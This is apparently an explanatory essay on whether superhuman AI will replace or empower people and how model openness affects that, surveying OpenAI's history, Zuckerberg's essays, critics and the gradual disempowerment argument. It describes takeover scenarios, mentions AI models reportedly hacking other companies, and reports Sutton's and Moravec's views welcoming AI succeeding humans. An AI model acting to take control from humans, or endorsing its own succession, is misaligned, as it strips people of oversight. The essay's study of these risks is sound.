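# Will superhuman AI replace or empower people, and does openness change the answer?

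## What would it mean for superhuman AI to replace people or to empower them?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already write software and prove theorems, and several companies want to build ones that outperform people at almost every intellectual task. People disagree about what would happen to humans after that. On one view, AI would push them out of their jobs and out of the decisions that govern their lives, because nobody would need them. On another, it would make each person more capable, as many earlier tools did, provided that enough people had access to it. A related dispute is about openness, or whether developers should keep their models on their own machines or publish them for anyone to download. This is a separate question from whether AI would replace or empower people, though much of the disagreement is about how the answer to one affects the other. People often conflate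 the two, using "open" to mean "empowering" and "closed" to mean "replacing".

Superhuman AI here means AI that outperforms the best people at nearly all cognitive work. It need not be able to do physical work, such as fixing a tap. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at roughly the median person's level on most cognitive tasks. Its "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) must outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. Superhuman AI, as defined here, lies between the two. The press defines superintelligence more loosely. CBS News' *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence* describes it as AI with cognitive abilities superior to those of humans, which is vague enough to cover very different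 systems.

Current AI systems are not yet superhuman, and how far they fall short varies by task. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI can do, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now finish tasks that take a human expert about a week. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that they still do worse than people on work that needs judgment, such as scoring philosophical arguments. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye gave models the regular tasks of staff at the research group Epoch AI, and the two best models averaged 65% on the marking scheme. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*,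 uses data on use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that even week-long figures like this overstate what models can do, because they manage only much shorter tasks in messy real work.

### Outcomes and tasks

Replacement means that AI does the work and makes the decisions, and people lose the influence that came from being needed. Empowerment means that people can achieve more of what they want and keep the final say over matters that affect them. Both words describe outcomes for a society. For a single task, the terms are automation, when a machine does the task instead of a person, and augmentation, when a machine helps the person doing it achieve more.

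Counting the tasks AI automates doesn't measure how far it replaces people. The washing machine automated the laundry, and hardly anyone feels replaced by it. An assistant that lets one solicitor handle the files of five augments that solicitor's work, but it may leave the other four looking for jobs. Understanding AI's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* notes that AI seems to be transforming programming, but the mass unemployment many people expected there has not come so far.

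The definition of empowerment depends heavily on the words "final say". In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with a man who builds AI at one of the big laboratories. He expected a (hopefully benevolent) AI to rule humanity permanently. He did not prefer this, but he thought it much better than everyone dying, and Teslo writes that many people in San Francisco count it among the better outcomes. People under such a ruler might live long, comfortable lives and get more of what they want than anyone does today. They would still not be empowered, because they could not overrule the AI if it refused them something. Someone who cares only about how well people live will find that conclusion strange, and this difference in values probably explains some of the disagreement about AI.

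### Jobs, votes and control

"Replace" can mean at least three things: people lose paid work, they lose political influence, or they lose control to the AI itself. Writers switch between these meanings without saying so.

The familiar kind of replacement is in paid work, where a firm stops hiring if it can run an AI for less than a salary. Even if AI took over all paid work, people would still have something to do. Genewein and colleagues consider defining ASI as the point at which a system alone performs as well as the same system together with a large group of humans, so that the humans add nothing. They decide against this "human obsolescence" definition, partly because it could wrongly suggest that people would have no role. People would still be needed to use the AI for things that people find worthwhile, and a person may choose a result without contributing anything to producing it.

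Citizens' political influence rests partly on law and partly on their usefulness to the state. Governments need taxpayers, workers and soldiers, so they have a reason to keep them reasonably content. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a state living mainly on taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Elections could continue as before but have less effect on what the government does.

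Control passes to AI when AI systems decide what happens and no group of humans can reverse it. This could come about through ordinary business, without the revolt shown in films. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture that gives its author's views and not the company's, describes a firm whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and allocate the capital, all better than human competitors who also use AI. If people only slow such a firm down, its managers and owners have a powerful incentive to stop directing it and let the AI run it. If the same incentive spread across the economy, humans would lose control of commerce.

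Each of these losses can happen without the others. Pensioners do no paid work but can still vote. A dictatorship may employ everyone while denying them political influence. If a junta owns a superhuman AI that fully obeys it, the citizens have lost their political influence even though humans still control the AI. An engineer could even call that AI aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals it is meant to pursue, which in this case are the junta's. A fully employed electorate could also vote to let an AI set the budget and run the courts, then find that it can't reverse the decision. So evidence that people will keep their jobs doesn't yet show that they will keep their political influence, and a promise that "humans" will stay in control doesn't specify which humans will.

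### Absolute and relative power

Suppose a tenant gets an AI adviser that reads her lease, applies housing law and drafts letters at any hour, help she could not afford before. The adviser increases her absolute power, meaning what she is able to do. But her landlord has a thousand such advisers. They test every clause of the next lease, work out which tenants would pay more rather than move, and send a forty-page reply to each complaint. Her relative power, meaning what she can do compared with what he can do, may well have fallen.

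Suppose that before AI she could pay for two hours of a lawyer's time a month and the landlord could pay for twenty. Now she has one AI adviser working around the clock, or about 720 hours a month, and he has a thousand such advisers. She gets 360 times as much legal work as before, but the landlord now gets a thousand times as much as she does, up from ten times.

How much this hurts her depends on what they are fighting about. If the law flatly forbids the rent rise, one good adviser is enough to find the rule, and the other 999 on his side change little. But the ratio matters a great deal when the winner is whoever searches longer, bids higher or wears the other side out. Many of the things she wants from AI, such as help learning Portuguese, involve no opponent.

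Kulveit and colleagues make a similar distinction for humanity as a whole. In what they call relative disempowerment, people keep or increase their wealth through shares, government transfers or a basic income, while AI systems control a growing part of the economy and make more of its decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich, for instance because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy.

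Hopeful statements about AI are often easiest to defend as statements about absolute power. In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta's chief executive, Zuckerberg, predicts that "each person will become more capable of shaping the future, not less". Everyone can gain abilities at once. But shares of influence over a common decision add up to a fixed whole, so every individual's share can rise only if the share held by firms, governments or other institutions falls. Zuckerberg plans a free version for billions of people and an auction for people who want more compute, the chips and electricity that run AI. The tenant would then have her adviser, but the landlord could still buy a thousand of them.

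Falling prices do not settle the question either. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload is likely to fall at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. The tenant could then afford to run much more AI, but the landlord's money would also buy more by the same factor.

Another question is how much power people have relative to AI. *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published with OpenAI on 30 November 2026, says that AI should maximize human empowerment. For the same reason, it calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

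### Degrees of openness

A developer can be open about some things and secretive about others, so Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* treats openness as having several dimensions, each with its own degrees. The current dispute most often involves broad access, open weights, open-source AI and published research.

Broad access means that many people may use a model, such as a chatbot, through a website or an app, while its owner keeps the weights, the trained numbers that determine how the model behaves. Users can ask questions, delegate work and often build products on top of the model. The owner can log what they do, refuse some requests, raise the price, replace the model overnight or close their accounts. The owner can also pledge to give up one of these powers while keeping the rest. For example, CBS News reports that Zuckerberg has committed to a "fully private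 mode" in which Meta could not see people's information, but Meta could still withdraw the service.

With open weights, anyone can download the model, run it on their own hardware and modify it, for example by training it further on their own records. The developer can still attach licence terms, withhold its data and training code, and decline to publish the next version, but it cannot monitor, update or switch off copies running on other people's machines. Users need suitable hardware, which is a significant requirement for a large model.

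Open-source AI requires more than weights. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of a definition for AI on 28 October 2024. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025), the terms must grant everyone the freedom to use, study, modify and share the system. The developer must also release the weights, the complete source code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Someone with enough compute could then look at what went into the model, remove part of it and retrain, which weights alone do not allow.

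The developer of an open-source model keeps fewer powers. The Open Source Initiative's draft of *The Open Source AI Definition* that preceded version 1.0 defines freedom of use as use for any purpose, without asking permission. Under this definition, a developer may require modified versions to carry the same terms, but a ban on military use, for instance, would disqualify the model as open source.

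An open-source AI model need not come with its training data, and this has been the main point of dispute. Some people argue that nobody can fully reproduce or check a model without all of its data. The Open Source Initiative's FAQ, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, responds that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, because the law often lets developers train on data they may not share, such as medical records. A detailed description of those records would at least let another hospital assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients.

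A model with open weights is not necessarily open source. When volunteers tested existing models against the OSI's definition, Pythia from EleutherAI and OLMo from the institute AI2 passed. People could download Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral, but both failed because they lacked required components or came with incompatible legal terms. Everyday usage still blurs this distinction. CBS News quotes Zuckerberg as promising to release "some open source models", then describes the planned Muse Glimmer as a model with open weights. The Linux Foundation grades openness in three tiers instead of using a single pass mark.

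A developer can publish research alongside any of these arrangements or without any of them. A paper that explains a training method helps readers with enough skill, data and compute to build something similar, but it doesn't give anyone else a model to run. The developer keeps full control of its own system but cannot take back the published method.

### Who holds the AI, and what becomes of people

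Whether people are better off with AI is a separate question from how many of them hold it, so the two need separate axes. People hold AI if they can direct it and have enough compute for that to matter. This is different from openness. AI is still concentrated if anyone can download a model but only three companies own machines large enough to run it at scale. Many competing services could spread AI fairly widely without anyone publishing weights, although their owners could still withdraw access.

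Critics of the hopeful view focus most on the possibility that AI replaces people even if nearly everyone has it. Kulveit and colleagues observe that the debate is often about a small group of humans gathering power, and add that people might effectively hand much of it to AI systems instead. In *The Silent Consensus*, for example, a firm's managers give up control because rivals will outpace them if they don't. That pressure can exist without one company owning all the AI, and if anything it grows as more rivals have it.

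| | AI widely held | AI concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Empowering | Most people direct capable AI of their own, get more of what they want from it, and nobody can override all the others. | A few firms or a government run the AI, but people gain from using it, and courts and elections still bind the owners. |
| Replacing | Nearly everyone has superhuman AI, yet firms, public offices and households keep handing it work and decisions until nobody needs people for either. | A small group, or an AI system that answers to no one, can do without everyone else's work and ignore their objections. |

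## Who expects which outcome, and how did openness come to divide them?

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, made an early case for open-source AI. He wanted developers to publish the design of superhuman AI, and he also expected it to take every job. He did not assume, as many people in the dispute now do, that AI would empower people if many people had it and replace them if only a few did.

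In *Open Source AI* (2008), Hibbard forecast 100% unemployment if legal and economic systems stayed as they were. Machines would do all work more efficiently than people, their owners would grow very rich, and most other people would have no way to support themselves. The rich would also buy artificial extensions to their brains, and people with cheaper brains would be shut out of politics because they would no longer understand the languages the most intelligent humans and machines used to conduct it. Hibbard thought only changes in the law could prevent this. Publishing an AI's design would not restore anyone's job, but he thought it would make good laws easier to get.

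Hibbard wanted openness mainly to prevent corruption. Politicians and company directors act on behalf of other people, who need to see what they are doing to stop them from cheating. Hibbard argued that the designers and funders of superhuman AI act on behalf of all humanity, whether they like it or not, so the public should see their design. He also doubted that anyone could prove mathematically that an AI would stay friendly as it changed, and he thought the next best safeguard was inspection by as many people as possible. He admitted that his evidence for the good effects of openness was anecdotal. It came from his own graphics software, whose users were generous and never fell into flame wars.

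Hibbard acknowledged that malicious or incompetent people could use a published design. He answered that well-meaning people would have to build better AI first and use it to stop them. He thought there would be time for this, because progress up to human level would be gradual and years or even decades might follow before any explosive improvement. He accepted secrecy for nuclear weapons but rejected the comparison with AI, because an elite could become stronger by using AI selfishly, while using nuclear weapons would wreck the economy it depends on.

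### OpenAI's founding and Alexander's reply

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research company, with Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and that as many people as possible should share in it. The company said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. But the statement did not commit OpenAI to releasing every model.

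OpenAI's launch statement originally included the word "safely", which is missing from the version now on its website. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), published on the day of the launch, quotes the phrase "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", as does MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). The website now has only "as possible". The wording may have changed within days, since *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted the shorter version six days after the launch.

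In interviews, the founders went further and argued that wide access to AI would protect against its misuse. Alexander's essay quotes Altman telling the journalist Steven Levy that he expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence and to be "open source and useable by everyone". Levy asked whether this would also empower a Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most humans are good and together restrain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He added that if one AI were far more powerful than everything else and went wrong, nothing could counteract it. Greenspun (2023), in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*, quotes Musk telling Levy that the "best defense against the misuse of AI" was to let as many people as possible have it.

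Alexander thought this was a terrible idea, and he opened with a parable. In 1920, some public-spirited elites fear that one country will monopolize the atomic bomb, so they invent a bomb that anyone can build from car parts. It usually blows up half the planet unless the builder gets it exactly right. The elites send instructions to every household, and within a week the whole planet is destroyed.

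Alexander then imagined a race between two developers. Dr. Good would test a powerful AI for years before switching it on, while Dr. Amoral would not bother. If Dr. Good publishes each discovery, Dr. Amoral can download it and skip the testing, so the most careless developer in the world would be the first to switch on a powerful AI. The argument assumes that AI might jump from the level of an animal to far beyond humans in a very short time (a "hard takeoff"), and that people might be unable to control or correct the result. He conceded that OpenAI's plan made the most sense if progress was slow and control was easy, because the main worry would then be who held the AI.

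But he did not find concentration frightening enough to justify the risk. Microsoft had seemed about to take over the internet before Apple and Google overtook it. Rich people might get premium AI, but they already get premium versions of most things. He thought a government would probably act before any company came close to matching its power. Even a world run by Google seemed to him much less bad than human extinction. He ended with some doubt, hoping that the founders were smarter than he was and knew something he did not.

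Hibbard (2016) replied to Alexander the following March in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. Alexander had supposed that slow progress would lead to many AIs of roughly equal strength. Hibbard expected a few large ones, because only a few institutions could afford the computers for the first human-level AI, and its earnings would pay for still more intelligence. He most feared that these systems would manipulate people by working persuasion into ordinary conversations with consumers. He argued that people could notice and resist this if they knew what AI was used for. He also asked how anyone could know that Alexander's Dr. Good was good. Hibbard supported openness, as did OpenAI's founders Altman and Musk, but they hoped it would spread power, while he wanted it because he thought power would be concentrated anyway.

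People who worried about AI also disagreed with each other about openness. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, observed that AI safety researchers were divided on it, and that many people had good reason to fear concentrated power over AGI.

### How OpenAI moved away from openness

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that OpenAI's founders had privately treated openness as negotiable from the start. In June 2015 Altman proposed building the first general AI and using it "for individual empowerment", with a continuing discussion about what to open-source and what to keep back. In November he suggested bylaws requiring board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

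On 2 January 2016 an unnamed correspondent sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded it to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that it would make sense "to start being less open" as the company got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that OpenAI did not have to share the science. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

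OpenAI put a milder version of this in its Charter. Clark (2018), testifying for the company to the US House of Representatives in April 2018, described the Charter as recently published. In the Charter, OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". But it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in the future. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems "that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI therefore aimed to build machines that could do most people's jobs and to ensure that everyone benefited from them.

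OpenAI's mission statement in its 2016 tax filing included a wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". OpenAI dropped that passage in 2018, and by 2024 it had cut the whole statement to one sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*). American non-profits must describe their mission to the tax authority, which can use the description to judge whether they still deserve their exemption.

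The first well-known refusal to release a model came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only a small version. GPT-2 wrote fairly convincing text, and OpenAI feared that people would use the full model for fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model's weights that November. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles*, Altman now regards the worries as overblown, though he credits the episode with leading to OpenAI's strategy of releasing systems gradually. With GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI sold access but did not release the weights.

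OpenAI had a financial reason for secrecy as well as a safety one, since a company can charge more easily for a model that nobody can download. OpenAI (2024) recalls realizing in early 2017 that AGI would need billions of dollars a year, far more than a non-profit could raise. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) quotes his complaint that it had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft. OpenAI replied with the January 2016 emails and argued that its mission had never implied open-sourcing AGI. It said it was empowering people by offering a free service that hundreds of millions used.

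OpenAI still talks about empowering people. The first two principles in its policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026) are "Democratization", which means resisting the concentration of power, and "Empowerment". The company published two models with open weights in August 2025 but kept its strongest ones closed. OpenAI's *Our principles* allows for periods when the company might have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", which it could do only with models whose weights it has not released.

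Other leading laboratories take a similar approach. Google publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models but keeps Gemini closed, and Anthropic offers its Claude models only as a service. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects enormous benefits from AI but thinks most people underestimate how bad the risks could be. Someone who holds both views has a reason to prefer broad access through a service to open weights, because the service's developer can still refuse dangerous requests.

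### Zuckerberg's path to "The Future is for Everyone"

*OpenAI Email Archives* includes an April 2016 email in which a journalist sent Musk's office some of Zuckerberg's recent remarks. Zuckerberg had called Musk's fears of AI "hysterical" and predicted that machines would always be subservient and never "superhuman", unless people really messed something up. Musk replied with OpenAI's founding argument, that the power of AI should be widely distributed and that no one company or person should control it. Zuckerberg himself made much the same argument ten years later.

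Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, first made the case for open models at length in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter published in July 2024 with Llama 3.1, a large model with open weights. He compared open models to Linux, the free operating system that overtook its proprietary rivals, and argued that they would keep a few companies from gathering all the power. He also said openness made business sense for Meta, which had been frustrated by Apple's rules for phone apps and did not want to depend on another company's closed AI. Unlike its rivals, Meta did not rely on selling access to models for its income.

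A year later, Zuckerberg was writing more about what AI is for and less about openness. In his essay *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), quoted by the technology news site Futurism, he accused other developers of aiming at "automating all valuable work" and leaving humanity to live "on a dole of its output". He said Meta would instead give people a personal AI to direct towards whatever they valued. He also wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

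Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that Meta's intentions hardly mattered. He expects people to lose their jobs even if Zuckerberg carries out his plan to give everyone a superhuman AI, because business owners would have one too and "they will personally choose to automate others' work, if they can". Meta could try to forbid this, but customers would move to a provider that allowed it.

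*The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026, is the fullest version of the case. Zuckerberg opens with two questions, who will have access to superintelligence and what they will direct it towards, and offers three principles:

- Individual empowerment is the source of prosperity. Progress has often come from outsiders, such as the brothers in a bicycle shop who believed people could fly, so the best way to prosper is to give everyone better tools.
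- Invention should be the main purpose of superintelligence. People can ask only so many questions in a day, but he sees no limit to the number of valuable things that AI could invent for them.
- A balance of power is the foundation of safety. People disagree about what a good life is, so no single AI could be benevolent to all of them, and it is safer for many people to have AIs that check one another.

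He concludes from these that wide distribution would bring more jobs over time, make misuse easier to defend against, and keep even self-improving AI in check. He finds it strange that people who expect AI to eliminate most jobs are rushing to build it. He also rejects the usual approach to alignment, in which a developer gives its models one central set of values. He wants each agent to share its user's goals, within legal and safety limits. Axios' *Zuckerberg* quotes him as "more worried about centralization" than about any specific risk that others discuss.

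In the essay, Zuckerberg promised to open only some of Meta's models, a narrower commitment than the title suggests. Muse Glimmer, which Meta announced the same day, can run on a personal computer. Muse Spark 1.2 is more powerful, and Axios reported that Meta would open the weights of "a version" of it in the coming weeks. Zuckerberg did not promise to always publish Meta's best model, or the data and code needed to rebuild one. He hopes billions of people will use personal agents, which they would get through Meta's service.

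Zuckerberg's plan is mostly broad access, with some open weights. Meta would choose which models to publish, and its independent directors would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing them. He presents this as a check on himself, while acknowledging that Meta remains founder-controlled.

### The critics of Zuckerberg's essay

Several critics thought he was presenting openness as a principle because Meta had no better option. The Week's *Meta*, a digest of press reactions, quotes the Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee, who wrote that Meta lacks an all-powerful closed model only because it "failed to build a competitive one". Will Oremus of The Atlantic mocked him for posing as a critic of corporate power while running a $1.5 trillion company. The digest also includes a defence by Adam Thierer in National Review, who welcomed an optimistic answer to so much doom and argued that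 not every AI is dangerous enough to keep closed.

The commercial motive is plausible. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, report that Meta has struggled to keep up with rivals that did not open their models, and Zuckerberg gave business reasons for openness in 2024. OpenAI was also behind when it promised to share its work; on launch day Musk told the staff they were "outmanned and outgunned" by larger organizations. These cases give some reason to doubt that a company would stay open after taking the lead, although two cases are weak evidence of a pattern and a self-interested argument can still be correct.

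Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg about open-source AI but not about Meta's role in it. He told Chan and Ortutay that shared access to open models helps protect systems such as voting and public benefits against AI hackers. But he wanted as much competition as possible, arguing that if everyone used AI designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if the models were fully open source.

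Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, which republished Alexander's essay in 2015. His objection was more basic: he told Chan and Ortutay that Meta's path was "ultimately one of human replacement and disempowerment". He pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies, and asked why Meta or anyone else expected to control something far smarter and faster than people.

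Aguirre's objection would apply equally to a closed laboratory, because nobody is empowered by holding a system they cannot control. He wants governments to pause the development of advanced AI and steer it towards controllable tools, which he thinks could still bring scientific breakthroughs and help individuals flourish. He shares Zuckerberg's aim of empowering people, but would pursue it by not building superhuman AI for now, rather than by giving it to everyone.

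### Full automation and succession

Some people expect AI to replace humans in paid work and are content with that. Mechanize, a company that Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett founded in 2025, openly aims to automate all work. It builds simulated workplaces in which developers can train AI to do office jobs. Besiroglu has argued that people would not necessarily become poor if wages fell, because they also receive income from rents, dividends and government benefits. He expects full automation to produce enormous wealth. His view depends little on whether the AI has open weights.

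The roboticist Hans Moravec went further in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected intelligent machines to surpass people and take their place, but he thought of them as humanity's descendants, which can make being replaced seem less like a defeat. In *Robot* (1999) he suggested that people could meanwhile live on taxes from companies run by robots, with the retirement age gradually falling until nobody had to work. People might live comfortably this way, but they would depend on machines that could run without human help.

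Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for success), argued in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* that AI will inevitably succeed humans as the leading form of intelligence, and that people should plan for this without fear or resistance. He has also argued against central control of AI and for decentralized cooperation. He shares Zuckerberg's dislike of concentrated power but does not insist that humans keep the final say.

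### Doubts about the premise

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, do not find superhuman AI a useful way to think about the future. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change factories because owners had to reorganize the work around it. They expect AI to spread at a similar pace, with people increasingly employed to direct and supervise it. They think people can limit an AI's power to affect the world without capping its abilities. Their predictions are mainly about how fast firms and public bodies will adopt AI and how much authority they will give it, so better test scores alone would not refute them.

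Narayanan and Kapoor worry that restricting AI to a few trusted developers would reduce competition and create single points of failure. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to absorb and recover from attacks and accidents. Open models help because more people can study them and build defences. So Narayanan and Kapoor support openness, but they don't expect it to give everyone a superhuman assistant.

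Other critics think the argument between openness and caution misses the question of ownership. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* discusses two letters from July 2026. In one, technology companies called for wider use of open-weight models. In the other, employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to slow frontier development. According to the article, the likely result is that AI spreads through society while a few companies own the strongest systems and help write the rules for them.

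Under this view, a downloaded model gives the public access to a corporate product but no share in owning or governing it. An individual can run a small model at home, but a large company or government agency also has the data centres, private records and specialists to use a big one at scale, perhaps to monitor that same individual. Even a fully open-source release would not change who owns the chips and cloud services. Truthout accepts that open weights can give researchers in poorer countries some real independence, for instance in adapting a model to a local language. But the workers who label the data would still have no say in how companies use the result.

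The table sets out the main positions. Where someone's view depends on a condition, the second column includes it.

| Who holds the view | Expected outcome | Role given to openness |
|---|---|---|
| Hibbard | AI takes every job unless laws change, and a few large AIs shape society. | It lets the public watch the people who build AI. |
| OpenAI's founders in 2015 | AI empowers people if many of them have it. | It spreads AI, though the founders privately expected to reduce it later. |
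| Alexander | AI may destroy humanity if it improves suddenly and is hard to control. | It lets the most careless developer set the pace. |
| OpenAI in 2026 | AI empowers people who use it through a service. | It is optional, because the service provides access. |
| Zuckerberg | AI empowers individuals if it is widely distributed. | It helps to prevent centralization, alongside cheap access through Meta. |
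| Adler | Business owners with superhuman AI automate other people's work. | Wider access does not prevent this. |
| Aguirre | Superhuman AI replaces people, while controllable tools could empower them. | It does not solve the problem of control. |
| Mechanize | AI does all work, and people live well on other income. | It matters little. |
| Moravec | Machines succeed humans as their descendants. | It plays no real part. |
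| Sutton | AI succeeds humans, who should prepare for it. | He opposes central control but does not expect decentralization to stop succession. |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI spreads slowly and people stay in charge. | It makes society more resilient. |
| Truthout | Companies keep their power under either open or closed AI. | It gives people access without ownership. |

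## Could people lose influence even if AI does what its users ask?

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence even if AI improves in small steps and no human or machine sets out to seize power. They argue that this could happen because institutions that now depend on people would gradually stop needing them. They set aside the questions of who will own AI and whether anyone can control it.

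*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could end or cripple civilization, counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Depending on AI, or letting it make decisions for a few years, would not be enough. But people could be permanently disempowered even while they were numerous and well off.

### Why institutions serve people

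Kulveit and colleagues offer two reasons why companies, governments and media give people a fair amount of what they want. People steer these institutions deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The institutions also depend on people, for example as customers and readers, so none of them can let people fare too badly. Nobody has ever seen a society without this dependence, so its effect is easy to overlook.

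Ordinary people have leverage even where nobody votes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, points out that dictators have had to keep their subjects alive, able to work and fight, and not angry enough to rebel. He thinks this leverage comes less from paying taxes than from what people could do if provoked, such as strike, revolt or stop turning up for work.

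Superhuman AI would weaken this dependence, and competition would make the technology hard to refuse. A firm that keeps its human accountants loses customers to a rival that runs an AI for a fraction of the cost, and a general who insists on human pilots may lose to one who doesn't. Mowshowitz adds a step he thinks Kulveit and colleagues left implicit: like the managers in *The Silent Consensus*, owners will let their AI systems act without supervision to keep up with rivals. A person could then own an AI and profit from it without directing it.

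People could lose influence even if AI does exactly what they ask, as a simple contest shows. Two teams, each made up of people and AI, compete, and at the end of every week only the more powerful team survives. The people in team A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The people in team B ask for the same thing, on condition that they stay in charge. That condition can only rule out options, so team B can never do better than team A and will sometimes do worse. Sooner or later team A wins, and its people may no longer be in charge.

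The weak point in this argument is the rule that the loser disappears. If team B can survive a bad week, it can keep its people in charge and lose only some market share. Some wars between states come close to eliminating the loser, but most markets don't, since many firms last for decades without being the most efficient. The argument therefore depends on how strong competition would be, which Kulveit and colleagues don't measure.

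### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues trace the process through the economy, culture and the state. In the economy, people lose their wages and their part in business decisions, though whether wages would collapse is a question for economic theory. Without wages, people also lose influence as customers, because firms make what their customers can pay for. People could start to lose influence before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will first compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less well, important work will drift away from what people care about while people still do it.

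Culture could drift because AI would produce much of what people read, watch and listen to, and might also keep them company. In the past, a creed that made its followers starve or stop working tended to die out with them or lose ground to more practical ones. If machines did the work, a society could adopt a creed that was terrible for its members and still be rich and well defended. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes that criticizes most of the argument, accepts this point, but notes that people would still choose what to consume and that most have a strong instinct against dying.

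The state would need citizens less if AI companies paid the taxes and AI systems staffed the ministries and the army. Politicians might ask an AI which laws to pass, how to draft them and what the current law is. Human decisions could come to seem slow or like a security risk.

Each loss also makes the others harder to reverse. Voters could use the state to protect their incomes, but companies that profit from automation can spend some of that money on lobbying and advertising. People could protest, but a government with powerful AI could shape what they believe and make it harder for them to organize. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system follow its designer's intentions is not enough to stop the process, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

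Mowshowitz expects this "gradual" process to take years rather than decades, and he reports that Benjamin Todd, who summarized the argument, estimated perhaps five to ten years.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a narrower argument, about incentives, in *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series from April 2025. They say powerful actors, such as states and corporations, look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten those actors' hold on power. A government builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. Silicon Valley companies have done their engineers' laundry because engineers were scarce and could go elsewhere.

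Once AI can do the work, spending on people brings no financial return. Drago and Laine consider the common objection that people will still want human teachers. They agree that parents probably will, but doubt that anyone with money would have a reason to fund the school.

Drago and Laine compare this with the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A state that lives on oil revenue (a "rentier state") can fund itself without educating anyone. They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5% of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If AI companies came to supply similar shares elsewhere, those countries would be developing the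 same problem.

*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that became part of the series, is mainly about humanity's collective position and whether society could still change, rather than about some people being richer than others. If people's work no longer matters, outsiders can't rise by being good at something, and those who already hold power could keep it indefinitely.

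### What happened in the oil states

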